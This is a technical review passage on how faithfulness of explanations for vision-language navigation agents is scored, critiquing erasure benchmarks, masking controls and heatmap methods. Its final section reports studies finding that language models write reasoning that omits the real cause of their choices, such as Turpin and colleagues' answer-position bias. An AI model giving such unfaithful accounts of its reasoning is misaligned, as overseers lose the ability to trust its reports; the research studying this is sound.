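The results come from an earlier generation of agents. EnvDrop dates from 2019, and Rec-VLN-BERT appeared in 2020 and at a conference in 2021, so both were already a few years old when Chen and colleagues presented the benchmark in Kraków in autumn 2023. Gradient times input rivalled the best method on one of these models but trailed attention on the other, so there is little reason to expect the 2023 ranking to carry over to VLM-based models.

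No later study appears to have rerun the benchmark or added newer models to its table. Chen and colleagues noted that their procedure would work for any method that produces importance scores, and named propagation-based methods, which pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer, as candidates. They also identified visual explanations as the main gap, and most of the later work focused on those.

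Makowski and colleagues cite the benchmark only to point out that earlier work on explaining navigation agents did not cover VLM-based models. In one experiment, though, they use a similar method, moving the agent along a fixed route so that its views stay comparable when they blur its past frames. They use the dataset's correct path, whereas Chen and colleagues used the agent's own.

Sun and colleagues reuse the annotations but not the test. They use Landmark-RxR to match parts of instructions to places along a route. Their results on eight newer models also give a reason to be careful about choosing one explanation method for all of them. They asked whether acceptable moves were more common when the explanation highlighted the right landmark. For Uni-NaVid, the answer was a weak yes with gradients and a weak no with attention.

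Two further studies from 2026 score faithfulness differently. Yao and colleagues mask the highlighted parts of camera views and subtract the average effect of random masks, a correction the word benchmark lacked. *DEFT* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of agents that use a large language model as their planner. It treats the agents as black boxes, so it works with surrogates.

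## What can distort an erasure score

Erasing words can lower the probability of an action even if the model never relied on them, or leave it unchanged even if the model did. Most of the known causes of such errors could affect the word benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Several affect some explanation methods more than others, so they could change the methods' ranking as well as their scores.

### Unfamiliar inputs

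A navigation model trained on complete instructions has probably never received one like "Go to the living room, then turn, stop near the stove inside the". Its confidence in every action may drop simply because the text is broken.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar look of erased images can lower accuracy in image recognition. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A network that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information the task required, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images' unfamiliar look.

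The researchers built a benchmark on this finding, called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It tests an explanation method in four steps:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the method.

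One test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Removing the useless features first quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, so the worst possible ranking would have looked good. Retrained models kept their accuracy until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove. Integrated gradients did best in the navigation benchmark, but on real photographs neither they nor plain gradients did better than a random ranking.

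Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets and five training runs for each setting. Hong and colleagues trained Rec-VLN-BERT on R2R for 300,000 iterations, which takes a little over two days on one GPU at the fastest speed they report. At that speed, five runs for each of the six explanation methods would take more than two months for a single model, dataset and value of k, plus the time to compute explanations for the whole training set.

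A more basic objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. A retrained agent might learn to use "kitchen" once "stove" is missing, even if the original agent never did. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network extra clues. In an instruction, a blank after "turn" would show a retrained agent where the decisive word had been.

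Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a finished heatmap improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses neither the model nor the image and so cannot add information about the model. They link this improvement to the shape of the erased area. Retrained networks reached 28% accuracy when one random rectangle removed half of each bird photograph, but 71% when scattered random pixels removed the same amount.

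Erasing words could introduce a similar bias. Erasing four neighbouring words may remove a whole phrase, such as "turn left at the", while erasing four scattered words leaves most phrases readable. A method that gives neighbouring words similar scores could therefore get a better erasure score without being more faithful. Comparing the effect of erasing random phrases with that of erasing random scattered words would show whether navigation scores have this bias.

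Hase and colleagues state the problem differently. They argue that, for a single trained model, the probability clearly fell because someone replaced the words. But the model never learned how to respond to such an input, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and other training choices. People who read a faithfulness score expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

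To fix this, they train the model on incomplete texts from the start. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same correct answer. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between deleting words and replacing them.

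Retraining also changed the comparison between explanation methods. On a sentence-inference task with ordinary models, LIME had a SUFF of 20.0 points and integrated gradients had 43.8. With the retrained models, the scores were 27.1 and 32.9. The gap shrank from about 24 points to about six, so much of a large lead in an erasure test may come from how the model handles broken text.

Rec-VLN-BERT has some protection against this problem. Its 62.8% success rate in the benchmark matches that of the version Hong and colleagues built on PREVALENT, which *Towards Learning a Generic Agent for Vision and Language Navigation via Pre-Training* (2020) introduced. PREVALENT was trained partly to predict masked words, so mask tokens are not completely new to Rec-VLN-BERT. This pretraining doesn't help with deleted words, and EnvDrop had no such pretraining.

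Developers could train navigation agents on incomplete instructions too, but this might strengthen the habits that explanations are supposed to expose. An agent that has to pick the correct doorway after reading two words out of 30 can only learn to guess from the view and from typical routes. The resulting scores would also apply to the new agent, so they would be useful only if people go on to use that agent.

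### Unequal amounts of text

Some tests use the importance scores as probabilities instead of erasing a fixed number of words. In one such test of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of staying in the text. A method that gives mostly high scores keeps more of the text than one that gives mostly low scores, so it gets a better result even if it ranks the words no better.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how misleading sufficiency comparisons can be when methods keep different numbers of words. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, integrated gradients 18, and Value Zeroing 8. The random scores beat all six established methods on sufficiency, and only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, did better.

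The correction is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps an average of 1.64 words and the second keeps 2.4. With a target of 0.6, α is 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second. Each word then has the same probability of being kept under both methods, so both receive the same result.

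Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets between 0.05 and 0.95, with 15 random samples per target, giving 285 altered texts for each explanation and measure. After the correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency with both language models tested, but for comprehensiveness with Llama they still beat attention and two other methods. Equalising the amount of text makes a comparison fairer, but it does not guarantee that the methods compared are better than chance.

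Chen and colleagues avoid this error by erasing the same number of words for every method. As a result, their benchmark doesn't account for how large the differences between scores are. The error could still occur in any navigation test that erases every word that scores above a set threshold.

### No comparison with chance

Erasing the four words with the most attention changed 28.7% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions on R2R. Chen and colleagues did not test random erasure, so their results don't show how much better than chance attention is at identifying important words. If erasing four random words changed 10% of decisions, attention would be a poor guide that still identifies some important words, but if it changed 28%, attention would be barely better than chance.

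Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare every explanation with random sets of words of the same size. They first calculate how much of the prediction survives when only the chosen words remain:

retention = (s(kept words) − s(no words)) / (s(full text) − s(no words))

Here s is the model's score for its original answer. In the invented living-room decision, the agent went left with probability 0.80 given the full instruction and 0.72 given only "left" and "kitchen". If the probability with a blank instruction were 0.40, retention would be (0.72 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40), or 80%. Subtracting the blank-instruction score removes the part of the decision that needs no words, which SUFF leaves in.

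Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should beat about half of them. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, and "anti-faithful" if it is below 50%.

They tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets, for 56 combinations in total. When they deleted the other words, 18 combinations were anti-faithful, and 14 of those used gradients. The gradients often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. "Worse than random" is too strong for some of the 18, since several win rates were between 48% and 50% and only two were below 40%. Still, a test without random sets would have missed all 18.

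A poor explanation can also get a high raw score. In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty erased sentences from the written reasoning of large commercial and open models. One Llama model had a raw COMP score of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because erasing random sentences did similar damage. The raw score and the win rate led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. These counts depend on the cut-offs, which were 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate.

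The study also found no sign that plausible explanations are more faithful. On sentence inference, an explanation's overlap with the words people had marked was almost unrelated to its win rate, with correlations within 0.04 of zero for all three models. With about 400 texts per model, the test could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.14, so a weak relationship remains possible.

Using 50 random sets makes an ordinary test take about 50 times as much computation, but a navigation benchmark could need much less. Scoring one explanation method on a six-step episode takes 84 model steps, so scoring all six methods takes 504. A random set of words doesn't depend on the decision, so a single replay of the route can score all six decisions. Fifty random sets with four kinds of alteration would take 50 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 steps, and every explanation method could share the results. The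 total would be 1,704 steps, about 3.4 times the original 504. A single average for random erasure, like the one in ERASER, would need only one random set per episode and would add 24 steps.

### Repeated information

If an instruction mentions the stove twice, an explanation that highlights only one mention can have a COMP of zero even though it has found a real cause. Comparing the score with chance doesn't help, because four random words out of 30 include both mentions only 1.4% of the time. Random sets would also score close to zero, so the explanation would look no better than a guess.

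When an instruction repeats information, SUFF can be good even if COMP is poor. This combination is therefore a sign of repetition, but it can also mean that the model can make the decision without the instruction. Running the model on a blank instruction would distinguish the two.

Hooker and colleagues recommend erasing increasing amounts of the input and looking for a sudden drop, which should occur when the last copy of the information is erased. Testing five amounts instead of one would take five times as many steps in the navigation test. Erasing every pair of words is more thorough but takes far more computation, since a 30-word instruction has 435 pairs and a 113-word instruction has 6,328.

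It takes less work to treat all mentions of a landmark as one unit and erase them together. The landmark labels for R2R would make this fairly easy. This method would account for the two mentions of "stove", but it would miss overlap between different words, such as when "kitchen" gives the agent the same information as "stove". It would also miss overlap between the text and the camera view. If the agent stops at any stove it sees, erasing the word may have no effect unless the tester also hides the stove.

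### Methods that resemble the test

An explanation method has an advantage if it works in the same way as the test that scores it. Hase and colleagues tested an extreme case, which they call random search. It draws random sets of words, calculates COMP or SUFF for each, and returns the best set it finds within a fixed number of model runs, typically 1,000. On SUFF, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

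Whether that makes random search a good explanation method depends on how much one trusts the score. Hase and colleagues accept optimising the score directly if the model has trained on incomplete texts. Ordinary models can respond erratically to broken text, and the search can exploit this. On sentence inference, random search reached a SUFF of −1.5 with ordinary models, meaning that they were slightly more confident with the selected words alone than with the full text. With models that had trained on incomplete texts, its best SUFF was 15.4. SUFF changed little on the other datasets, but COMP became worse on every one.

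None of the six methods in the navigation benchmark searches in this way. Integrated gradients come closest to the test because they also compare the full instruction with one that lacks information, although their blank instruction uses padding tokens, which the test doesn't use. The attention methods make no comparison with missing words.

This does not invalidate the lead of integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effect of a chosen kind of change, and removing words is a reasonable choice. But the lead may not extend to other changes, such as swapping "left" for "right". The similarity between method and test is much closer when a method that blurs image patches, such as ISS, is scored with a test that also blurs patches.

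One remedy is to test with a kind of erasure that none of the methods uses. Basu and Chakraborty replace words with random ones from other texts, after blocking words that would reveal the answer. For Llama 3.2 on sentence inference, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when they deleted words but 42.6% when they replaced them. In five of 28 comparisons of the two operations for attention, the win rates fell on opposite sides of the 55% threshold. For navigation, the replacement words would often be instructions themselves, such as "stairs" or "right", so a tester would have to block nearly every direction and landmark.

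The choice of replacement token can matter just as much. In a small test on 100 short film reviews with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with unknown-word tokens. Chen and colleagues use both operations on EnvDrop but publish only the average. EnvDrop is a very different model, so its results may not diverge as much, but reporting them separately for each operation would show whether they agree and require no extra runs.

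### Effects through the agent's history

The navigation benchmark erases words from the start, so it measures a word's total effect on a decision, including any effect through the agent's memory. Some explanation methods may measure only the word's direct effect at the step in question.

In Rec-VLN-BERT, the equations of Hong and colleagues give a word two ways to influence step t. The model reads the encoded words X again at every step, and it also reads the state sₜ₋₁, which contains information from earlier readings. The full gradient for word i is therefore a sum:

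dpₜ/deᵢ = (∂pₜ/∂X)(dX/deᵢ) + (∂pₜ/∂sₜ₋₁)(dsₜ₋₁/deᵢ)

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through history. A program that treats the state as a fixed input at each step computes only the first term.

Chen and colleagues give formulas for their gradients but do not specify whether the backward pass continues through earlier steps. They ran short of GPU memory when computing integrated gradients on RxR. Keeping all the earlier steps could have caused this, but so could running many versions of a long instruction. It is therefore unclear how far the gradient methods and the test measure the same thing.

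The difference could be large. In the invented example, erasing "living" and "room" from the start lowered the probability of going left by 0.25, but erasing them only at the second step lowered it by 0.01. A method that measured the direct effect would correctly rank both words low, but the benchmark would penalise it for missing a cause.

The two attention methods clearly have this mismatch, because they use only the current step's weights. They may perform poorly partly because they measure less of each word's influence than the benchmark does. Grad-CAM has part of the same problem in Rec-VLN-BERT. It uses gradients with respect to the encoded words, but the same encoding pass also produces the agent's initial state as a separate output. Grad-CAM therefore misses whatever the words contribute through that state, even if its gradients pass through every step.

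A benchmark could score both the direct and the total effect. For the direct effect, the tester would keep the state from the original run and change the instruction only at step t. Each decision then takes one model step instead of a replay of every step up to t, so a six-step episode takes six steps instead of 21. For gradient methods to measure the total effect, the program has to store the calculations from every earlier step, which takes a lot of memory on long routes.

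VLM-based models mostly avoid the problem, since they receive the whole instruction afresh at each step, unless they also carry written reasoning forward.

### Moves that the altered instruction does not describe

Replaying the original route keeps the agent's views the same, but it can force moves that don't match the shortened instruction. Suppose the tester keeps only "left" and "kitchen". At the first step, the agent may give stopping the highest probability, but the replay moves it into the living room. Rec-VLN-BERT records each move in its state, so by the second step its state includes a move that isn't in the shortened instruction. If the agent then becomes less likely to turn left, the cause may be this mismatch rather than the missing words.

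Such conflicts are probably common when few words remain. With only the top four words from integrated gradients, Rec-VLN-BERT changed 31.1% of its decisions on R2R. If each decision independently had that chance of changing, the agent would have selected a move off the route at least once before its sixth decision in about 84% of replays. This estimate is rough because some decisions are much easier to change than others, and because the benchmark chooses the four words to preserve only the last decision.

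The model must sometimes have left the expected route during training, because Hong and colleagues trained it partly on the correct paths and partly on moves sampled from its own probabilities. But it always had the full instruction then, which it could use to detect a mistake. An instruction cut to four words gives it much less information for doing so.

If these conflicts distort the scores, erasure should change more decisions late in a route than early, even when the erased words are random. Chen and colleagues report only averages over all steps. The replay already produces the agent's preferred action at each step, so a tester could count the conflicts before each decision and report separate scores for replays with and without them. This would take no extra computing, but in the tests that keep only a few words, there might be hardly any late decisions without earlier conflicts. Letting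 the agent follow its own choices would remove the conflicts, but what it sees would then change along with its instruction.

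## Scoring heatmaps over current and past views

The term "benchmark" does not cover heatmaps. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues proposed a method for making heatmaps for VLM-based models, along with scores for comparing it with existing methods. They tested NaVILA, NaVid and StereoNav in continuous R2R and RxR, and the main results are for NaVILA.

Past frames are the main difficulty. With the instruction "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television", a heatmap of the current view alone would miss a television that has already gone out of view, while a sum over all frames would mix it with the pool table. This mixing can easily happen with *NaVILA* (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024), because the model's sample of past frames always includes the first. If the pool table was visible at the start, it stays in the input until the agent stops.

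### From word-patch pairs to a heatmap

To explain an action at step T, the method of Yao and colleagues works as follows:

1. **Score every pair of a word and a patch.** For word i and patch j in frame t, multiply the attention A from the word to the patch by the gradient of F, the logit of the chosen action, with respect to that attention. Keep only positive products and add them up over the attention heads in layers 8 to 15, with a weight α that favours heads with large gradients: Mₜ(i,j) = Σ α [A × ∂F/∂A]₊
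2. **Estimate each frame's stage.** Add up the scores over the frame's patches to get each word's share, pₜ(i). The stage μₜ is the average position of the words, weighted by these shares, where 0 is the first word of the instruction and 1 is the last.
3. **Weight the past frames.** Frames with a stage close to that of the current view count for more. The weights are proportional to exp(−|μ_T − μₜ| / 0.25).
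4. **Reweight the current view.** Average the word shares of the past frames using these weights, which gives p̄(i). Then multiply every current score for word i by 0.7 + 0.3 p̄(i).
5. **Make the heatmap.** Add up the current scores over the words and filter out isolated bright patches.

The pool-table instruction has 12 words. Suppose an old frame's score is split equally between "pool" and "table", a recent frame's between "stop" and "television", and the current view's between "stop" and "front". The stages are then 0.32 for the old frame, 0.77 for the recent frame and 0.64 for the current view. The recent frame gets a weight of 0.67 and the old one 0.33, so the pool table still has a third of the influence. Step 4 multiplies the current scores for "stop" by 0.80 and those for "front" by 0.70.

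This correction is mild, and its effect is usually even smaller. The word shares add up to 1 over the whole instruction, so most multipliers stay close to 0.7 when the instruction is long. The stage estimate is also crude, because a frame linked equally to the first and last words gets the same value as one linked only to the middle. The correction applies only to the current view, so if the television appears only in a past frame, it can show up in that frame's map but never in the refined one.

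The filter in step 5 comes from Token Activation Map (TAM), where it can also remove small landmarks, such as a picture on a wall. Yao and colleagues weaken the filter wherever a patch and a word are strongly linked. Suppose 90% of a patch's score comes from "picture", and 40% of that word's score falls on the patch. The link's strength is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the original filter would cut the patch's score from 10 to 2, the weakened one applies only 1 − 0.6 = 40% of that cut, leaving 6.8.

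All these scores start from the attention between instruction words and image patches. But the position where the model generates its action can also attend to the patches directly. If patterned wallpaper triggers a turn through this direct attention, the scores will not reflect it.

### DEX-AR as a baseline

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses this direct route to explain the text that VLMs generate. For each generated token, it computes the gradient of the token's score in every layer with respect to the attention from the latest position to each image patch. It weights each attention head by how far its largest gradient on the image exceeds its largest gradient on the text, and gives a weight of zero to heads that respond more to text.

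To test the maps, Bousselham and colleagues replaced up to 90% of an image's pixels with an average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. For the model BakLLaVA on photographs of single objects, DEX-AR scored 18.10, while the next best method, integrated gradients, scored 13.50. On questions about images, the differences were small, and for another model, LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR only tied for first place.

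A model needs little from the text to name an object in a photograph, but to navigate it has to combine the view with an instruction. The attention heads that do this may well respond more to words than to image patches. DEX-AR would then discard them, which might explain its low scores in navigation.

### The masking score

Yao and colleagues measure faithfulness by masking the regions a heatmap highlights. They take the action a* that the model chose with its full input and calculate the rise in its negative log-likelihood, where q is the probability the model gives to that action:

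ΔNLL = log q(a* | clean input) − log q(a* | masked input)

Masking any part of an image can disturb the model, so they also mask random regions and subtract the average effect:

corrected ΔNLL = ΔNLL(highlighted regions) − average ΔNLL(random regions)

Suppose the model turns left with probability 0.80. Masking the highlighted doorway lowers this to 0.40, and two random masks lower it to 0.75 and 0.70. The natural log of the probability drops by 0.69 for the doorway and by an average of 0.10 for the random masks, so the corrected score is 0.59. A heatmap no better than chance would score about zero.

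The original probability appears in both terms and cancels out, so the corrected score compares only the two kinds of masking. A score of 0.32 means that the action is typically 27% less likely after masking the highlighted regions than after masking random ones.

Because the score uses logarithms, it is the same for a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.45 as for a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, whereas COMP would give 0.45 and 0.01. The score also has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can produce a good average. If masking made the chosen action a thousand times less likely in one decision out of 20 and had no effect in the other 19, the average would be 0.35. Yao and colleagues report neither the spread of the scores nor the number of decisions they tested.

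### How good a control are random masks?

Random masking can itself lower accuracy. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), the model answered 83.8% of questions about images correctly. Masking random regions lowered this to 77.7%, and masking the same number of regions with the most attention lowered it to 36.5%. Random masking would therefore also have caused about six points of the 47-point fall. Yao and colleagues publish only the difference between the two effects, so readers cannot tell how much random masking affected their models.

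A fair control should hide as much of the image as the mask it is compared with. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) uses random regions of matched size to test heatmaps for robot arms. Sun and colleagues also match the shape, by shifting the landmark's mask to a part of the frame where it does not overlap the landmark. Without a matched shape, a compact mask over a doorway might be compared with scattered squares, which damage an image differently. Yao and colleagues specify neither the size nor the shape of their masks.

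They also do not say whether they mask past frames. If they mask only the current view, the model can still use a television in an earlier frame, so a heatmap that correctly highlights the television could score close to zero.

The choice of fill still matters after subtracting the random effect. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, masked breast scans in several ways and measured a classifier's remaining confidence, where lower is better. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random masking 0.355. When they instead stopped the model from attending to the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random masking 0.512. The black patches were so disruptive that their location hardly mattered. The test used only one classifier, which was right 57% of the time on 116 scans, but the same thing could happen with a navigation model that was never trained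 on masked views. Yao and colleagues don't report what they fill the masked regions with.

### Precision measures plausibility

The second score compares heatmaps with labels for the objects in each scene. Yao and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to estimate how relevant each object category is to the instruction. Each pixel gets the relevance of its category, or the highest relevance if several categories apply. An automatic threshold then separates highlighted pixels from the rest, and precision is the average relevance of the highlighted pixels. If 40 highlighted pixels lie on a television with a relevance of 0.9 and 60 lie on a wall with a relevance of 0.2, precision is (36 + 12)/100 = 48%.

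The heatmap is the only part of this calculation that comes from the navigation model. Two agents that turn for different reasons are scored against the same target, and a heatmap that correctly shows that an agent relies on wallpaper gets a low score. Precision therefore measures plausibility, like the overlap scores of Li and colleagues on which it is based.

The score is also a poor measure of the problem the method is supposed to solve. The relevance weights come from the whole instruction, so the pool table is as relevant when the agent stops at the television as it was at the start. A heatmap that still highlights the pool table at the end is therefore not penalized.

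### Results for NaVILA

The table gives all results in per cent, as Yao and colleagues do, so a corrected ΔNLL of 0.3198 appears as 31.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and precision.

| Method | R2R faithfulness | R2R precision | R2R F1 | RxR faithfulness | RxR precision | RxR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 9.12 | 11.21 | 21.13 | 7.04 | 10.56 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 7.13 | 9.65 | 23.32 | 6.24 | 9.85 |
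| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 35.91 | 23.68 | 27.83 | 28.62 | 28.22 |
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 43.70 | 36.93 | 28.46 | 42.41 | 34.06 |

All four methods beat random masking on average. On R2R, the new method is well ahead in faithfulness. Masking the regions it highlights makes the chosen action about 27% less likely than random masking does, compared with 16% for Grad-CAM. On RxR, the figures are 25% and 24%, a gap that could easily be noise.

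The F1 scores on RxR hide this. The new method leads Grad-CAM by 5.84 points, which looks like a clear win. But if Grad-CAM kept its own faithfulness score and had the new method's precision, its F1 would be:

2 × 27.83 × 42.41 / (27.83 + 42.41) = 33.61

On RxR, giving Grad-CAM the new method's precision while keeping its own faithfulness would raise its F1 by 5.39 points, or 92% of the 5.84-point gap. Giving it the new method's faithfulness while keeping its own precision would add only 0.32. The better F1 on RxR therefore mainly reflects more plausible heatmaps. On R2R, the same substitutions would add 1.47 points from precision and 10.15 from faithfulness. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to precision on both datasets, which is right only for RxR.

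Combining faithfulness and precision into an F1 score is questionable. Shifting a heatmap towards the objects named in the instruction can raise its F1 even if the model ignores those objects. The relative weight of the two scores is also arbitrary, because switching from natural logarithms to base 2 would multiply every faithfulness score by 1.44 and leave precision unchanged.

TAM's very low precision probably comes from its subtraction step, which can remove the landmarks named in the instruction. The precision score rewards highlighting those landmarks.

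For NaVid and StereoNav, Yao and colleagues report only the new method's gain in faithfulness over DEX-AR, which ranges from 5.16 to 18.70 points across four comparisons. However, DEX-AR is the least faithful of the four methods tested on NaVILA. The new method leads DEX-AR by 7.33 points on RxR with that model, but leads Grad-CAM by only 0.63, so the gains for NaVid and StereoNav might also be smaller against a stronger baseline.

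### Which parts of the method help

Yao and colleagues also tested their method on R2R without its stage-based reweighting, without its spatial filter, and without either:

| Version | Faithfulness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.61 | 41.80 |
| Reweighting only | 27.81 | 43.28 |
| Filter only | 30.82 | 41.93 |
| Both | 31.98 | 43.70 |

The basic word-patch scores beat Grad-CAM by about nine points in faithfulness, which is more than 60% of the full method's lead. The filter adds about four points. Reweighting by stage, which gives the method its name, adds just over one point. This small gain is expected because the multipliers mostly stay near 0.7. There is no similar breakdown for RxR, where the full method's lead almost disappears.

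Scores based on attention and gradients may also be weak evidence about individual decisions, even if they beat chance on average. Sun and colleagues used a similar calculation on eight other navigation models. They checked whether hiding the landmark had a larger effect, relative to hiding the matched region, when the heatmap favoured the landmark more strongly. The correlation was positive for all 23 combinations of model, output type and frames, but its median was only 0.047 and its maximum 0.182.

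### Should a heatmap change between stages?

Yao and colleagues argue that existing explanations change too little as an agent moves through its instruction. To measure this, they compare the word scores from different decisions on the same route using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and higher the less they overlap. The average divergence was 0.33 for their method and 0.02 for TAM. The average similarity between heatmaps from different stages was 57.4% for their method and 96.8% for TAM.

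Much of the difference between the heatmaps probably comes from how diffuse TAM's are. The brightest tenth of its values contains 13.5% of the total, compared with 10% in a completely even map. Suppose two heatmaps each put 13.5% of their weight evenly on one tenth of the image and spread the rest evenly. Even if the highlighted tenths didn't overlap, the heatmaps' cosine similarity, the measure used here, would be 98.5%. Maps this flat therefore score as similar whether or not the highlighted area moves. For the new method, whose brightest tenth contains 43.4%, the same calculation gives 38%, so the score can reflect a change in the highlighted area.

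More seriously, a changing explanation is faithful only if what the model relies on changes too. An agent that follows one habit throughout should get similar word scores at every step. A method that matched the words to the agent's progress would score well on the divergence test but would be wrong about that agent.

NaVILA may not shift its reliance to later parts of an instruction as it moves along a route. Makowski and colleagues replaced growing portions of its instructions with antonyms, starting from the beginning, while moving it along a fixed route. Its planned moves changed most at early steps and relatively little later. For CorrectNav and DualVLN, later decisions stayed stable until the changes reached later parts of the instruction, as expected if a model relies on those parts as it progresses. NaVILA showed weaker evidence of such a shift. The test could have missed changes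 in NaVILA's confidence, but it doesn't support assuming that a faithful explanation of this model must change at every stage.

Deleting words from the prompt could settle the question. The test would take the words that the method ranks highest at step 7 and at step 21, and delete each set separately from the prompt at step 21. If the model has come to rely on different words by then, deleting the step-21 words should lower the probability of the chosen action more than deleting the step-7 words. This needs no replay with a VLM-based model. Yao and colleagues mask only images, so they don't test whether their word scores are faithful.

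### Using the scores to diagnose failures

Yao and colleagues nevertheless rely on those word scores to explain three wrong moves:

- An agent should go through a doorway on the right and then cross a hallway, but it turns left. The scores favour the later clause about the hallway, so they conclude that it moved on to the next part of the instruction too early.
- An agent should pass a stove on its way into the dining room, but it turns towards the stove. "Stove" scores higher than "passing by", so they conclude that it found the landmark and neglected the action.
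- An agent should turn right into the living room, but it goes straight on. "Kitchen", from the previous clause, scores highest and the turning instruction scores low, so they conclude that it understood only part of the current step.

The last two diagnoses depend on low scores for action words. The method may give these words low scores even when the model relies on them heavily, because a word's score includes only its attention to image patches. "Stove" matches something in the picture, but "passing by" and "turn right" may affect the action through the text alone.

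The first diagnosis is easier to check, by deleting the clause about the hallway and seeing whether the agent still turns left at the doorway.

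## Scoring explanations of closed language-model agents

Some navigation agents use a commercial language model as their planner. NavGPT sends GPT-4 a written description of each view, while MapGPT sends GPT-4V the images and a map in text form. Outsiders cannot compute gradients through these models, and Wang and colleagues treat their output probabilities as hidden too. COMP and SUFF are calculated from the probability of the chosen action, so a tester who sees only the action can't compute them. The agents may also choose a different action when rerun on the same input.

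Closed language-model agents do provide written reasoning. *NavGPT* (2023) presents the model's "thoughts" as a way to make its planning accessible and explainable, and the agent in *MapGPT* (2024) produces a thought, a plan and an action in a single response.

### Stated reasons

The best-known evidence against trusting such reasoning comes from question answering. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Wang and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to rely on an agent's reasoning, and add that text cannot show exactly which part of an image misled the agent.

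Navigation agents with newer models also show a gap between reasoning and action. *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested agents built like NavGPT and MapGPT. The models often named a staircase correctly in their reasoning, but the agent walked past it in a loop. When the prompt asked the models to reason from the map and the route so far, they often ignored both. Asking the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step lowered its success on R2R instructions from 27.5% to 21%. These results don't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, since an agent might rely on the staircase it names but misjudge its location.

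Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reaches them. They studied Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a short justification before it plans a path. On 200 samples, they compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was the same or worse.

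They then trained a critic to check whether the model's description fits the scene, whether its justification fits the description, and whether the planned path fits both the stated manoeuvre and the justification. They prove that faithful reasoning, as they define it, passes all these checks. Unfaithful reasoning can pass too, because a model may compute its action in some other way and still write a consistent explanation.

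*DV-VLN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Its agent checks its own candidate moves. One check hides a word such as "sofa" in the instruction and tests whether the model, assuming the agent makes the move, can recover it. This can help the agent pick a better move, but it does not show what caused the choice.

### Changing the reasoning

A stronger test is to edit the model's reasoning and check whether its action changes to match. If someone edits a driving model's text from "keep lane" to "turn right", Foutter and colleagues would expect a faithful model to turn right. Recent tests of this kind, on driving models and robot arms, differ sharply in their results.

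Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning and kept the images and the model fixed. The F1 score for its navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They also define a score for the reasoning's contribution:

c = log p(d | images, prompt, reasoning) − log p(d | images, prompt, padding)

This resembles COMP on a logarithmic scale, with the reasoning as the erased part, except that d is the correct decision rather than the one the model made. The score therefore measures whether the reasoning helps the model decide correctly, and is of little use for explaining why it took a wrong turn.

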